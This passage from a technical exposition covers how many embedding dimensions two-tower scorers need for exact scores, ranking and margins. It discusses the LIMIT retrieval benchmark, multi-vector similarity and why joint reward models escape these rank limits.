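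Far fewer dimensions and neurons are needed if the score depends on only a few features of each input. Suppose the score has the form $r(x,y) = \bar r(\xi(x), \xi(y))$, where $\xi$ extracts $k$ features and $\bar r$ has steepness at most $L$. Altabaa and Lafferty then need an embedding dimension of order $(L/\varepsilon)^k$ and a coding network of order $(L/\varepsilon)^{2k}$ neurons. The number of coordinates $m$ no longer appears in either exponent. A further network computes the features, with a number of hidden units of order $k/\varepsilon^2$ if they satisfy Barron's smoothness condition. For $L = 5$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two features, the embedding and coding network need 2,500 dimensions and about 6 million neurons, leaving out constant factors, even if the inputs have thousands of coordinates. The guarantee is for average squared error, and it requires that only a few features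 matter, which nobody has established for human preferences between texts.

### One encoder for two kinds of input

A shared encoder is no obstacle either when the two inputs are of different kinds. The kernel limit concerns tables with the same inputs along the rows and columns. In a prompt-by-response table $B$, the rows are prompts and the columns are responses, and the scores of two prompts or two responses with each other don't matter. We can therefore choose them freely. Put all the prompts and responses in one list and consider the table

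$$M = \begin{pmatrix} cI & B \\ B^{\top} & cI \end{pmatrix},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $c$ is a positive number. To check that $M$ is positive definite, take weights $u$ for the prompts and $w$ for the responses. The weighted sum in the definition is

$$c\|u\|^2 + 2u^{\top}Bw + c\|w\|^2.$$

Let $\sigma_1$ be the largest factor by which $B$ can stretch a vector. The middle term is then at least $-2\sigma_1\|u\|\|w\|$. If $c \ge \sigma_1$, the whole sum is at least $\sigma_1(\|u\| - \|w\|)^2$, which is never negative. So $M$, which has $B$ as its off-diagonal block, is positive definite, and a shared encoder can produce it.

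Even the table with 0 on the diagonal and 1 off it is possible if its rows are two prompts and its columns are two responses. One encoder can give the prompts the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the responses the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0).

The encoder must distinguish prompts from responses, and a label at the start of each text is enough for this. It can then compute $f$ for prompts and $g$ for responses, in the same dimension that separate encoders would need. With the label, a response that repeats the prompt no longer automatically gets the highest possible score, because the two copies of the text can have different vectors.

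The diagonal entries of $M$ are the squared lengths of the vectors. *The Order of the Inertia Bound for Random Graphs* (2026) uses matrices with this block structure to find the shortest vectors whose inner products reproduce a given table. Lengths matter because restricting vectors to length one limits the margin by which a scorer can separate good items from bad ones.

Okuno and colleagues allowed a different network for each kind of input in their approximation theorem, but stated it only for positive definite similarities. The block argument shows that this condition does not exclude any scores between two different kinds of input. It does exclude some when scores within one kind also count, as they do when a model compares responses with each other.

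### Kernels on two sets

A single encoder's kernel belongs to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions of one input. For two encoders, the counterpart is a pair of reproducing kernel Banach spaces, which have a notion of length but need not have an inner product. Wright and Gonzalez define the pair for a kernel $\kappa(x,y)$ whose inputs come from two sets. One space contains functions of $x$, the other contains functions of $y$, and a pairing that is linear in each argument maps one function from each space to a number. For every fixed $y$, the function $\kappa(\cdot,y)$ must be in the first space, and for every fixed $x$, $\kappa(x,\cdot)$ must be in the second. Pairing any $h$ in the first space with $\kappa(x,\cdot)$ must return $h(x)$, and pairing $\kappa(\cdot,y)$ with any $g$ in the second must return $g(y)$.

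For a two-tower scorer, the two spaces consist of the linear read-outs $\langle f(x), v \rangle$ and $\langle u, g(y) \rangle$, where $v$ and $u$ are fixed vectors. The definition does not require $\kappa$ to be symmetric or positive definite. Altabaa and Lafferty show that separate encoders can approximate any such kernel that arises from continuous maps into a Hilbert space, again uniformly over all pairs. This connects two-tower scores to kernel theory but places no new limit on them, since separate encoders could already approximate any continuous score.

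### Selecting the best item with attention

Transformers already contain two-tower scorers of this kind. In attention, the mechanism that relates positions in a text, a query $q$ is compared with items $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the output is a weighted average of the items with weights

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\beta\langle f(q), g(x_i)\rangle}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\langle f(q), g(x_j)\rangle}}.$$

The number $\beta$ controls how heavily the average weights high scores. Altabaa and Lafferty ask whether attention can always return the item most relevant to the query. They assume that each query defines a continuous ranking of all possible items, without cycles. Debreu's theorem from economics then gives a utility $u_q(x)$ that is higher for more relevant items. They also assume that the utility varies continuously with the query, and that with high probability the best item's utility exceeds every other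 item's by more than $\eta$.

Under these assumptions, suitable encoders bring $\langle f(q), g(x) \rangle$ within $\eta/4$ of the utility. The best item's score then exceeds every other score by at least $\eta/2$, and its weight is at least

$$1 - (n-1)\,e^{-\beta\eta/2}.$$

With a gap of 0.5, $\beta = 56$ is enough to give the best of 1,000 items 99.9% of the weight, and $\beta = 83$ is enough for a million items. The proof needs the approximation to hold for every pair. Wright and Gonzalez's theorem provides this, but the cell construction doesn't quite do so.

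The embedding dimension must again be as large as the utility requires, and the result covers only the choice of a single item. *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (2025) goes further and proves that one attention head, preceded only by linear layers, can approximate any continuous function of two input sequences. The head's output, however, is no longer an inner product of one vector from each sequence.

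The exponential in the weights also matters. Its power series has infinitely many terms, each a product of a query part and an item part, so the table of exponentials can have full rank even though the table of inner products has rank at most $d$. Wright and Gonzalez tested whether this helps by replacing the exponential with a square, which has only finitely many such products. Translation quality, measured by the standard BLEU score, fell from 30.41 to 29.56 on a German–English dataset and from 35.11 to 34.54 on an English–French one. They found no clear difference on sentiment classification.

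### What a fixed dimension leaves out

A real two-tower model has a fixed embedding dimension $d$, so some error must remain if the target table's rank is higher than $d$, however large the encoders are. The singular value decomposition gives the size of that error. It writes any table as

$$B = \sigma_1 u_1v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2v_2^{\top} + \cdots,$$

where the singular values $\sigma_k$ are non-negative and in decreasing order, the vectors $u_k$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the $v_k$. By the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping the first $d$ terms gives the smallest total squared error of any table of rank $d$. That error is the sum of the remaining $\sigma_k^2$.

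The capital-city table with −1 in its bottom-right corner has rank 3 and singular values 3, 1.93 and 0.52. Each cell below lists the scores for "Paris", "Rome" and "I don't know".

| Prompt | Target | Best with dimension 2 | Best with dimension 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 2, −1, 0 | 1.89, −1.11, −0.29 | 1.5, −1.5, 0 |
| What is the capital of Italy? | −1, 2, 0 | −1.11, 1.89, −0.29 | −1.5, 1.5, 0 |
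| Name a capital city in Europe. | 1, 1, −1 | 1.08, 1.08, −0.79 | 0, 0, 0 |

The squares of the target scores add up to 13. With dimension 2, the squared error is 0.27, about 2% of that total, and every row still has the right order. With dimension 1, the squared error is 4, or 31%. Dimension 1 keeps the difference between France and Italy but loses the third row entirely, so it doesn't represent that naming a capital is better than "I don't know".

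*Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (Zhao and Li, 2026) extends this to infinitely many inputs. It splits a two-tower scorer's error into one part from imperfect encoders and another from the missing singular values. Better encoders reduce only the first part. The singular values depend on both the score and how often each input occurs, so a scorer can completely miss a pattern confined to rare prompts with little effect on its average error. Zhao and Li suggest estimating the singular values from a sample of scores before training, to see whether a two-tower design is suitable.

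The number of dimensions a score needs depends on how quickly its singular values fall. Smooth scores need fewer dimensions than scores that make sharp distinctions. In one of Zhao and Li's examples, the inputs are points on a circle and the score is high only for nearby points. A scorer needs 3 dimensions to bring the relative squared error down to 10% when the width of the high region is 0.2, and 30 when it is 0.0125.

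As with a shared encoder, smoothness helps less when the inputs have many coordinates. Udell and Townsend (2017), in *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, argued that for a broad class of smooth scores, the rank needed to approximate every entry to within a fixed error grows only with the logarithm of the table's size, regardless of the number of coordinates $m$. Budzinskiy (2024), in *When big data actually are low-rank*, found that constants in their bound exceed $m^m$, so the bound depends on $m$. He proved bounds that don't depend on $m$ for narrower classes, such as suitably smooth functions of the inner product or of the distance between the inputs, but a prompt-response score need not belong to any of these classes.

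Average error is worst for a score that is 1 when the two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. With $N$ possible inputs, the table of scores is the identity matrix, whose singular values are all equal, so each dimension removes the same share of the error. Zhao and Li show that the relative squared error is at least $1 - d/N$. For strings of 8 bits, $N$ is 256, and a two-tower scorer needs 231 dimensions to reduce that error to 10%. A small joint model computes the same score exactly with 17 parameters. If each bit is written as 1 or −1, the inner product of two strings is 8 when they are identical and at most 6 otherwise, so the model can apply a threshold between those values.

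Average squared error can be a misleading measure for such a table, because nearly all its entries are zeros and small errors on them add up. Udell and Townsend observe that even a large identity matrix has a low-rank approximation that is close in every entry. Budzinskiy quotes a bound by which 30,002 dimensions are enough to bring every entry within 0.1 of its true value for ten million items, although the relative squared error with that many dimensions is at least 99.7%. The 8-bit strings need far fewer dimensions if only the order of the scores matters. Before the threshold, the joint model's score is the inner product of the two strings, so a two-tower scorer with 8 dimensions ranks the identical string first in every row.

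## How many dimensions correct ranking needs

Choosing the best of several sampled responses, or the top ten documents for a search, requires only their order. A two-tower scorer can often get the order right with far fewer dimensions than it needs to reproduce the scores. The difference can be large for the identity table, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere and represents $N$ queries with one relevant item each.

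Exact scores take $N$ dimensions, but Udell and Townsend observed that far fewer are enough to approximate every score to within $\varepsilon$. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have an inner product of size about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so when $d$ is of order $\log N/\varepsilon^2$, we can choose $N$ directions whose pairwise inner products are all below $\varepsilon$. This follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a suitable projection to that many dimensions nearly preserves the lengths of $N$ given vectors.

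Two dimensions are enough to rank each query's own item first when only the order of the scores matters. If the items are spaced evenly around a circle of radius one and each query has the same vector as its item, the inner product of a query and an item is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is largest when the angle is zero, so each query's own item scores highest.

| What the scorer must get right | Dimensions for 10 million items | Lead of the right item over the next |
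|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 10,000,000 | 1 |
| Every score within 0.1 | 30,002 are enough | at least 0.8 |
| Order only | 2 | about $2 \times 10^{-13}$ |

The last lead is too small to use in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Just below 1, consecutive 32-bit numbers are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so rounding would give the right item and its neighbours the same score. Correct ranking in practice therefore depends on the size of the lead as well as the dimension.

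### Sign rank

A relevance table has +1 where an item is relevant to a query and −1 where it is not. Its sign rank is the smallest dimension in which a two-tower scorer can give every +1 entry a positive score and every −1 entry a negative one. Weller and colleagues prove that ranking all relevant items above all irrelevant ones takes either that many dimensions or one fewer. When it takes one fewer, the sign rank's extra dimension holds a cut-off for each query. For example, the identity table with four or more items has sign rank 3, with two dimensions to place the items on a circle and one for the cut-off.

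Sign rank stays low whenever each query has few relevant items. If no query has more than $k$, then $2k+1$ dimensions are enough, however many items and queries there are. Bangachev and colleagues give the proof, which Alon, Frankl and Rödl found in 1985. Assign the items increasing numbers $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_n$, and give item $i$ the vector

$$g(i) = (1,\, t_i,\, t_i^2,\, \dots,\, t_i^{2k}).$$

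The inner product of this vector with a query vector $(u_0, u_1, \dots, u_{2k})$ is $u_0 + u_1t_i + \dots + u_{2k}t_i^{2k}$, the value at $t_i$ of a polynomial whose coefficients we can choose for each query. We therefore need a polynomial of degree at most $2k$ that is positive at the query's relevant items and negative at all the others. From $t_1$ to $t_n$, the required sign changes at most twice for each relevant item, once before it and once after it, so there are at most $2k$ changes. A polynomial of degree $2k$ can have a root at each of them.

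For example, put five items at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and let the second and fourth be relevant. The polynomial $-(t-1.5)(t-2.5)(t-3.5)(t-4.5)$ has the right signs:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Score | −6.56 | 0.94 | −0.56 | 0.94 | −6.56 |

The first coordinate adds the same amount $u_0$ to every item's score. This can change the scores' signs but not their order, so a scorer used only for ranking can drop the coordinate and use $2k$ dimensions.

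No smaller number works if every set of $k$ items is the answer to some query and there are at least $3k+1$ items. Suppose the vectors had only $2k$ dimensions. Any $2k+1$ item vectors would then be linearly dependent, so some weights $c_i$, not all zero, would give $\sum_i c_i\, g(i) = 0$. We can assume that at most $k$ of the weights are positive, because otherwise at most $k$ are negative and we can flip all the signs. Some query has exactly the items with positive weights as its relevant ones among the $2k+1$, with the rest of its $k$ relevant items elsewhere. Each product of $c_i$ with that query's score for item $i$ is positive or zero, and at least one is positive. But the products must add up to zero, a contradiction. The sign rank of this table is therefore exactly $2k+1$, and correct order takes exactly $2k$ dimensions.

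Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*, extend the result to Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. For all three kinds of score, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to $k$ and does not depend on the number of items. If every query had ten relevant documents, 20 dimensions would be enough for any number of documents.

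### Tables that stay hard

The polynomial construction doesn't help when about half the items are relevant to each query, since $2k+1$ then exceeds the number of items. Some tables of this kind have high sign rank. The standard examples are Hadamard matrices, square tables of +1 and −1 whose rows are perpendicular to each other.

Jürgen Forster proved in 2002 that a table $H$ of signs with $N$ rows and $n$ columns has sign rank at least $\sqrt{Nn}/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the table's largest singular value. His argument starts from vectors $U_i$ and $V_j$ in $d$ dimensions whose inner products have the right signs. A linear map applied to the $V_j$, with a compensating map applied to the $U_i$, leaves the inner products unchanged. Rescaling the vectors to length one then changes their sizes but not their signs. Forster's main step was to show that, after a tiny adjustment of the vectors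 if necessary, some such map spreads the $V_j$ evenly over all directions, so that $\sum_j \langle u, V_j\rangle^2 = n/d$ for every vector $u$ of length one. No inner product now exceeds 1 in size, so each is at least as large in absolute value as its square. This gives

$$\frac{Nn}{d} = \sum_{i,j}\langle U_i,V_j\rangle^2 \;\le\; \sum_{i,j}|\langle U_i,V_j\rangle| = \sum_{i,j}H_{ij}\langle U_i,V_j\rangle \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{Nn},$$

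and rearranging gives the bound on $d$.

An $n \times n$ Hadamard matrix has $\sigma = \sqrt{n}$, so its sign rank is at least $\sqrt{n}$. The identity table, written with $\pm 1$ entries, has $\sigma = N-2$, so the bound is barely above 1, which is consistent with the table's sign rank of 3.

A simple scoring rule can produce a Hadamard matrix. Suppose responses can have any combination of 25 features, each prompt names a subset of them, and a response is acceptable if it has an even number of the named features. The table has $2^{25}$ rows and columns, and a two-tower scorer needs at least 5,793 dimensions to always tell acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. A joint encoder only has to count the named features that the response has and check whether the total is even. Few people would want this rule, but it shows that a rule with a short description can have a high sign rank.

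Full rankings can also be expensive. Rozonoyer and colleagues consider a task in which every possible ordering of $k$ documents is the correct answer to some query. They score documents by their distance from the query, and they cite a geometric result that $k$ points in $n$ dimensions produce at most $k^{2n}$ different orderings by distance. There are $k!$ orderings in all, so the task is impossible unless

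$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln k!}{2\ln k}.$$

For 1,000 documents, this requires at least 428 dimensions.

Inner-product scores need exactly 999 dimensions to produce every ordering of 1,000 items, while counting gives only a lower bound. With fewer dimensions, there are weights, not all zero, that add up to zero and make the weighted sum of the item vectors zero. The same weighted sum of the items' scores is then zero for every query. But that sum would be positive if every item with a positive weight scored above every item with a negative weight, so no query can produce such an ordering. With 999 dimensions, placing the item vectors at the corners of a regular simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron) allows every ordering. Rozonoyer and colleagues prove the equivalent condition for a language model ranking the tokens in its vocabulary.

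Real tasks contain a tiny fraction of the $1000!$ orderings, and Rozonoyer and colleagues call their case idealised. The number of dimensions a ranking task needs therefore depends mainly on which combinations of answers it contains, and much less on the number of items.

### The best possible margin

The margin measures how clearly a scorer separates relevant from irrelevant items. It is the largest $m$ for which there is a cut-off $\tau$ such that every relevant item scores at least $\tau + m$ and every irrelevant item at most $\tau - m$. This is half the gap between the lowest relevant score and the highest irrelevant score. We fix the length of every vector at one, because otherwise multiplying all the vectors by ten would make the margin a hundred times larger.

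Bangachev and colleagues describe three practical benefits of a larger margin $m$. First, if an encoder's output changes by at most $L$ times the change in its input, then changing a query by less than $m/L$ does not change which items are retrieved. Second, a larger margin allows coarser rounding. About $\log_2(1 + 8/m)$ bits per dimension are enough to keep half the margin, which is 6.3 bits for a margin of 0.1 and about 30 for a margin of $10^{-8}$. Third, a scorer that can retrieve every set of $k$ items with margin $m$ can also retrieve every larger set of up to $k + 2km/(1-m)$ items. With $k = 100$ and a margin of 0.05, the limit is 110 items.

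The polynomial construction has a very small margin because each score is a product of up to $2k$ factors. With $n$ items spaced evenly between −1 and 1, an item next to a root contributes a factor of about $1/n$, and a query with many roots near the same item multiplies several small factors together. Bangachev and colleagues prove that the margin is at least

$$(2n)^{-2k}(2k)^{-1/4}.$$

This construction guarantees a margin of about $10^{-8}$ for 46 items with two relevant to each query, and about $5 \times 10^{-67}$ for 1,000 items with ten relevant. Other constructions may achieve larger margins, but if every set of $k$ items must be retrievable, the margin of any construction in $2k+1$ dimensions must shrink as the number of items $n$ grows, at least as fast as some fixed power of $k/n$.

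With unlimited dimensions, a simple construction achieves nearly the best possible margin. Each item has its own coordinate, and each query is the sum of its $k$ relevant items' vectors, divided by $\sqrt{k}$ to give it unit length. Relevant items then score $1/\sqrt{k}$ and all others score 0, so the margin is $1/(2\sqrt{k})$.

To see why nothing does much better, let $S$ be the set of $k$ items relevant to a query and let $\gamma$ be the gap in score. The average score in $S$ exceeds the average score outside it by at least $\gamma$. The query vector has length one, so the average item vector in $S$ and the average item vector outside it must be at least $\gamma$ apart. This has to hold for every set of $k$ items. But the average of the squared distance over all such sets is at most $n^2/(k(n-1)(n-k))$, by the standard formula for the variance of a sample mean. Therefore

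$$\gamma \;\le\; \frac{n}{\sqrt{k(n-1)(n-k)}}.$$

Wang and colleagues give the same ceiling, which approaches $1/\sqrt{k}$ when there are many more than $k$ items. The argument holds in any dimension, so adding dimensions cannot raise the ceiling.

Bangachev and colleagues prove that reaching this margin, of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, requires on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions, and that this many is enough. With $k = 10$, going from a million items to a billion raises $\log(n/k)$ only from 11.5 to 18.4. They use this slow growth to explain how vectors with about a thousand coordinates can be used to search enormous collections.

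Their main theorem covers every relevance table. If the best margin in unlimited dimensions is $m^*$, measured with the cut-off at zero, then a number of dimensions of order $\log(n)/(m^*)^2$ is enough to keep nearly all of that margin. They prove this by first negating the vectors of all items irrelevant to a query. A query vector with margin $m$ exists exactly when every weighted average of the resulting vectors has length at least $m$. A projection to fewer dimensions therefore only has to preserve the lengths of these averages, because suitable query vectors then exist in the smaller space.

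There are infinitely many averages, but each is within $1/\sqrt{T}$ of a plain average of $T$ of the vectors, repeats allowed. Across all queries, there are at most $(2n)^T$ plain averages. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma preserves their lengths in a number of dimensions proportional to $T\log n$, and $T$ need only be of order $1/m^2$.

For the identity table, the best margin is about 1/3 with the cut-off at zero and about 1/2 with a free cut-off. A scorer can nearly reach the best margin with on the order of $\log N$ dimensions. For a Hadamard matrix, the best margin is only $1/\sqrt{n}$. The theorem then gives $n\log n$ dimensions, which is more than the $n$ needed when using separate coordinates.

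Another of their constructions achieves intermediate margins. Each item gets a random direction $a$, and its vector lists the products of all pairs of coordinates of $a$. The query encodes the projection onto the space spanned by the relevant items' directions. An item's score is the squared length of its projected direction, which is 1 for relevant items and less for the others. The number of dimensions is proportional to $k^2$. For any chosen power of $1/n$, a large enough constant of proportionality keeps the margin from falling faster than that power.

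### The LIMIT benchmark

Weller and colleagues built LIMIT to test whether embedding models run into such limits on simple questions. The first version of their paper relied on sign rank. Sign rank grows with $k$, the number of relevant documents per query, and not with the total number of documents, so it gives a weak requirement of only 4 dimensions when $k = 2$. They therefore replaced the argument with one that assumes a margin.

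The new argument counts how many query vectors fit on a sphere. Take two queries with different sets of $k$ relevant documents, and a document that is relevant only to the first. Its scores for the two queries differ by at least $2m$, so the query vectors are at least $2m$ apart. Balls of radius $m$ around all the query vectors then don't overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius $1+m$. Comparing volumes shows that at most $(1+1/m)^d$ of them fit. If every set of $k$ documents is the answer to some query,

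$$d \;\ge\; \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/m)}.$$

Weller and colleagues tabulate this bound for a margin of 0.1, including values for $k = 100$ and $k = 1{,}000$. The table below applies the formula to a million documents and also lists the largest margin possible with any number of dimensions.

| Relevant documents per query | Dimensions required by the bound at margin 0.1 | Best margin in any dimension |
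|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 425 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 3,296 | 0.016 |

A margin of 0.1 is a gap of 0.2, but the gap cannot exceed about 0.1 for $k = 100$ or 0.03 for $k = 1{,}000$. The inequality remains true for these values of $k$, but their entries describe scorers that cannot exist in any number of dimensions, whether 3,296 or a million. With many documents, a margin of 0.1 is possible only up to about $k = 25$. For $k = 2$, the bound is only 12 dimensions.

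#### Optimising the vectors directly

Weller and colleagues also looked for the limit by experiment. They gave every document and every query its own vector of length one, with no encoder, and adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers. Each pair of documents was the answer to one query. For each dimension $d$, they added documents until training no longer reached a perfect result. This critical number was 14 documents in 5 dimensions, 47 in 12 and 626 in 45. A cubic fits the results closely:

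$$n = -10.5322 + 4.0309\,d + 0.0520\,d^2 + 0.0037\,d^3.$$

Extrapolation gives about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096. The paper presents these as best-case figures, since a real encoder has to compute its vectors from text.

However, the polynomial construction handles any number of documents in 5 dimensions, so the curve cannot be a geometric limit. Much of the curve comes from the training loss. Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE, which turns a query's scores for all documents into probabilities and penalises a low probability for each relevant document. When a query has two relevant documents, raising one's score lowers the other's probability, so the loss also pushes their scores to be equal. Bangachev and colleagues show that if the two scores differ at all, the loss grows without limit as the scores are scaled up, even when both documents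 rank above all the others.

They repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no question with a shared, trainable cut-off. If the total loss falls below $\log 2$, every pair must be on the correct side. After 100,000 training steps, the sigmoid loss reached a positive margin in about 5 dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. Their InfoNCE runs were consistent with the earlier curve. The sigmoid loss also gave larger margins at the same dimension.

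#### The dataset and the results

Each document in LIMIT is a short profile that gives a person's name and fewer than 50 things they like, drawn from a list of 1,850. Each query is a question about who likes one particular thing, and exactly two people do. The answers to the 1,000 queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs of 46 people. The small version contains only those 46 people's profiles, and the full version adds 49,954 that are not relevant to any query.

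Weller and colleagues report recall, the percentage of relevant documents that appear among a model's top results. On the small version, random guessing would place about 4% of the relevant documents in the top two.

| Model | Dimension | Full version, top 100 | Small version, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever Llama3 8B | 4,096 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM 7B | 4,096 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embed | 3,072 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
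| E5-Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 8.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 Embed | 4,096 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Snowflake Arctic L | 1,024 | 3.3 | 19.4 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, many vectors per text | – | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25, word matching | – | 93.6 | 97.8 |

The first six are two-tower scorers. BM25 is also an inner product, but its vectors have a coordinate for every word in the vocabulary. It depends on exact matches. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked things with synonyms, BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3 Embed's fell by 38.9%. They also gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries in a single prompt. Gemini reads queries and profiles together, as a joint encoder does, and it answered every query correctly.

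A lack of dimensions cannot fully explain the low scores. The directly optimised vectors solved the small version in 12 dimensions, and the models in the table have at least 1,024. Even a scorer that had to answer a question about any of the 1,850 things would need at most 99 dimensions for any number of profiles, because no profile lists more than 49 things and swapping a table's rows and columns doesn't change its sign rank. A margin of order $1/\sqrt{49}$ requires a constant times $49\log(1850/49) \approx 180$ dimensions.

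Recall rises with dimension in these tests. GritLM's score on the small version goes from 7.8 with 32 dimensions to 38.4 with 4,096. But Weller and colleagues produced the shorter vectors by truncating the longer ones, which they note lowers the scores of models not trained for truncation.

A fine-tuning experiment by Weller and colleagues separates the effects of dimension and learning more clearly. They trained one encoder on the test queries. With only 32 dimensions, it ranked 85.5% of the relevant documents in the top two of 50,000, so an encoder can compute suitable short vectors once trained on the answers. Training the same encoder on about 2,000 similar queries about other things barely helped, with recall in the top ten never exceeding 2.8%.

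They conclude from the second result that unfamiliar data is not the cause. But *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (March 2026) identifies unfamiliar data as a major factor, along with a mismatch between what the models' scores measure and what LIMIT counts as relevant. Two thousand examples may be too few to teach an encoder to record every item in a list, so the fine-tuning result doesn't rule out unfamiliar data as a cause. Wang and colleagues found that simple embedding baselines fitted to LIMIT outperform the embedding models that Weller and colleagues tested, and they also reject a lack of geometric capacity as the explanation.

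### Several vectors per text

GTE-ModernColBERT did better than the two-tower scorers in the table. It keeps a vector for each token and compares two texts by Chamfer similarity, which takes each query vector's largest inner product with any document vector and then averages or sums these maxima. Because of the maximum, the score is not an inner product of one vector per text, so the embedding dimension does not limit the rank of the score table.

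A single long vector can imitate this score, but it may have to be extremely long. Jayaram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity*, study documents of up to $m$ vectors and ask for single vectors whose inner products match every score to within $\varepsilon$. An existing method called MUVERA does this in $m^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ dimensions for collections up to a certain size. They prove that this is close to the best possible. For every fixed $\delta$ between 0 and 1, some collections need more than

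$$m^{c/\varepsilon^{2-2\delta}}$$

dimensions, where $c$ depends only on $\delta$. The result requires $\varepsilon$ to be small and $m$ to be larger than some fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$. It holds even if each query is a single vector and the developer chooses the single-vector representation after seeing all the data. An automated system at Google based on Gemini found the proof.

The hard collections use the maximum as a logical "or". Take a rule that holds if at least one of its clauses holds, where a clause holds if all $W$ of its conditions are met. The document contains a vector for each clause and each set of positions where the query might place the relevant bits. The inner product of the query with one of these vectors counts how many of the clause's conditions are met. The maximum therefore reaches its top value exactly when some clause holds, and an additional vector gives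 all other cases the same lower value. The two values are at least $8\varepsilon$ apart, so scores accurate to within $\varepsilon$ would also approximate the table of true and false outcomes. An earlier theorem by Alexander Sherstov shows that, for suitable rules, no low-rank table can approximate these outcomes.

This lower bound applies to the scores, not the ranking. For the same collections, a single-vector scorer can count the satisfied clauses instead of taking a maximum. The count is zero when the rule fails and at least one when it holds, so a cut-off at one half separates the two cases. Each clause at each set of positions needs $2^W$ coordinates, one for every combination of bits the query might have there. Since a document has at most $m$ vectors, the scorer needs fewer than $2^W m$ coordinates in total. $W$ is constant once $\delta$ is fixed, so correct ranking needs a dimension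 at most proportional to $m$, while accurate scores need a dimension that is a power of $m$ and grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

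## The standard reward model: prompt and response read together

The usual reward model is a joint encoder, so the two-tower limits on rank and margin don't apply to it. It is limited instead by the information in its last hidden vector and the amount of computation that fits into one pass.

### From text to reward

Lambert gives code for the default design, which has four steps:

1. Join the prompt and the response into one text and split it into tokens.
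2. Run a language model over the tokens. In a causal model, the usual choice, each position can use only itself and earlier positions.
3. Take the final-layer hidden vector at the last real token, skipping any padding that makes the texts in a batch equally long.
4. Multiply this vector by a vector of weights and add a constant. The result is the reward.

The last token is the natural place to read from because only that position has access to the whole text. If $h(x,y)$ is its hidden vector, the reward is

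$$r(x,y) = w^{\top}h(x,y) + b.$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ make up the scalar head. With a hidden width of 4,096, the head adds 4,097 parameters to a model that may have billions. During training, the model scores the chosen and rejected responses in separate passes. The Bradley-Terry comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores, so $b$ cancels.

Some reward models for reasoning tasks apply a head at more than one position. An outcome reward model estimates at every token how likely the response is to reach a correct answer. A process reward model labels each reasoning step as correct, neutral or incorrect. These heads also use the same weights for every text.

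### Why the rank bounds do not apply

In a two-tower scorer's table, the cells in each row share a prompt vector, and the cells in each column share a response vector. In the standard reward model, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $w^{\top}h(x_i,y_j)$, and every cell can have its own hidden vector.

A single hidden coordinate is enough to represent any table of rewards, including a Hadamard matrix or the identity table for ten million items. If the layers below the head compute $h(x,y) = r^*(x,y)$, where $r^*$ is the reward we want, then a head with weight $w = 1$ reproduces it exactly.

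The hidden width does limit the rank of a different table. Suppose the model had several heads, such as one for accuracy and one for politeness, and the table had a row for each prompt-response pair and a column for each head. Each entry would be the inner product of a hidden vector and a head's weights, so the table's rank could not exceed the hidden width. With one head, the table has one column and its rank is at most 1, so a hidden width of 4,096 does not restrict it.

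In a causal model, the response's tokens attend to the prompt's hidden vectors in every layer, and nonlinear feed-forward layers transform the result each time. The final reward is therefore not an inner product of one prompt vector and one response vector, as it is in a two-tower scorer. The prompt's hidden vectors still depend on the prompt alone, so a developer can compute them once and reuse them for many responses, much as a search engine stores its document vectors.

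### What the universality theorems cover

One hidden coordinate can carry any reward only if the layers below can compute that reward. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* that transformers can approximate every continuous function from sequences of $n$ vectors to sequences of $n$ vectors on a closed and bounded region. The model must add trainable position vectors to its input, because without them shuffling the input would only shuffle the output. Each layer needs only two attention heads of size one and four hidden units, but the model may need a great many layers. The theorem also covers continuous rewards, since a reward is one coordinate of the last output vector.

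The proof also shows how a single number can represent a whole text. It rounds the input vectors to a grid. A stack of attention layers then gives each token a number, the inner product of its hidden vector with one fixed vector $u$, and for almost all inputs on the grid these numbers are all different. For example, the word "I" gets different numbers in "I am happy" and "I am Bob". Feed-forward layers can convert each number into whatever output the target function requires.

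This construction is far too large to build. It uses one attention layer for each possible token vector on the grid, plus one more. For a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens encoded in 15 binary coordinates, it would need 32,769 attention layers, even before allowing for positions.

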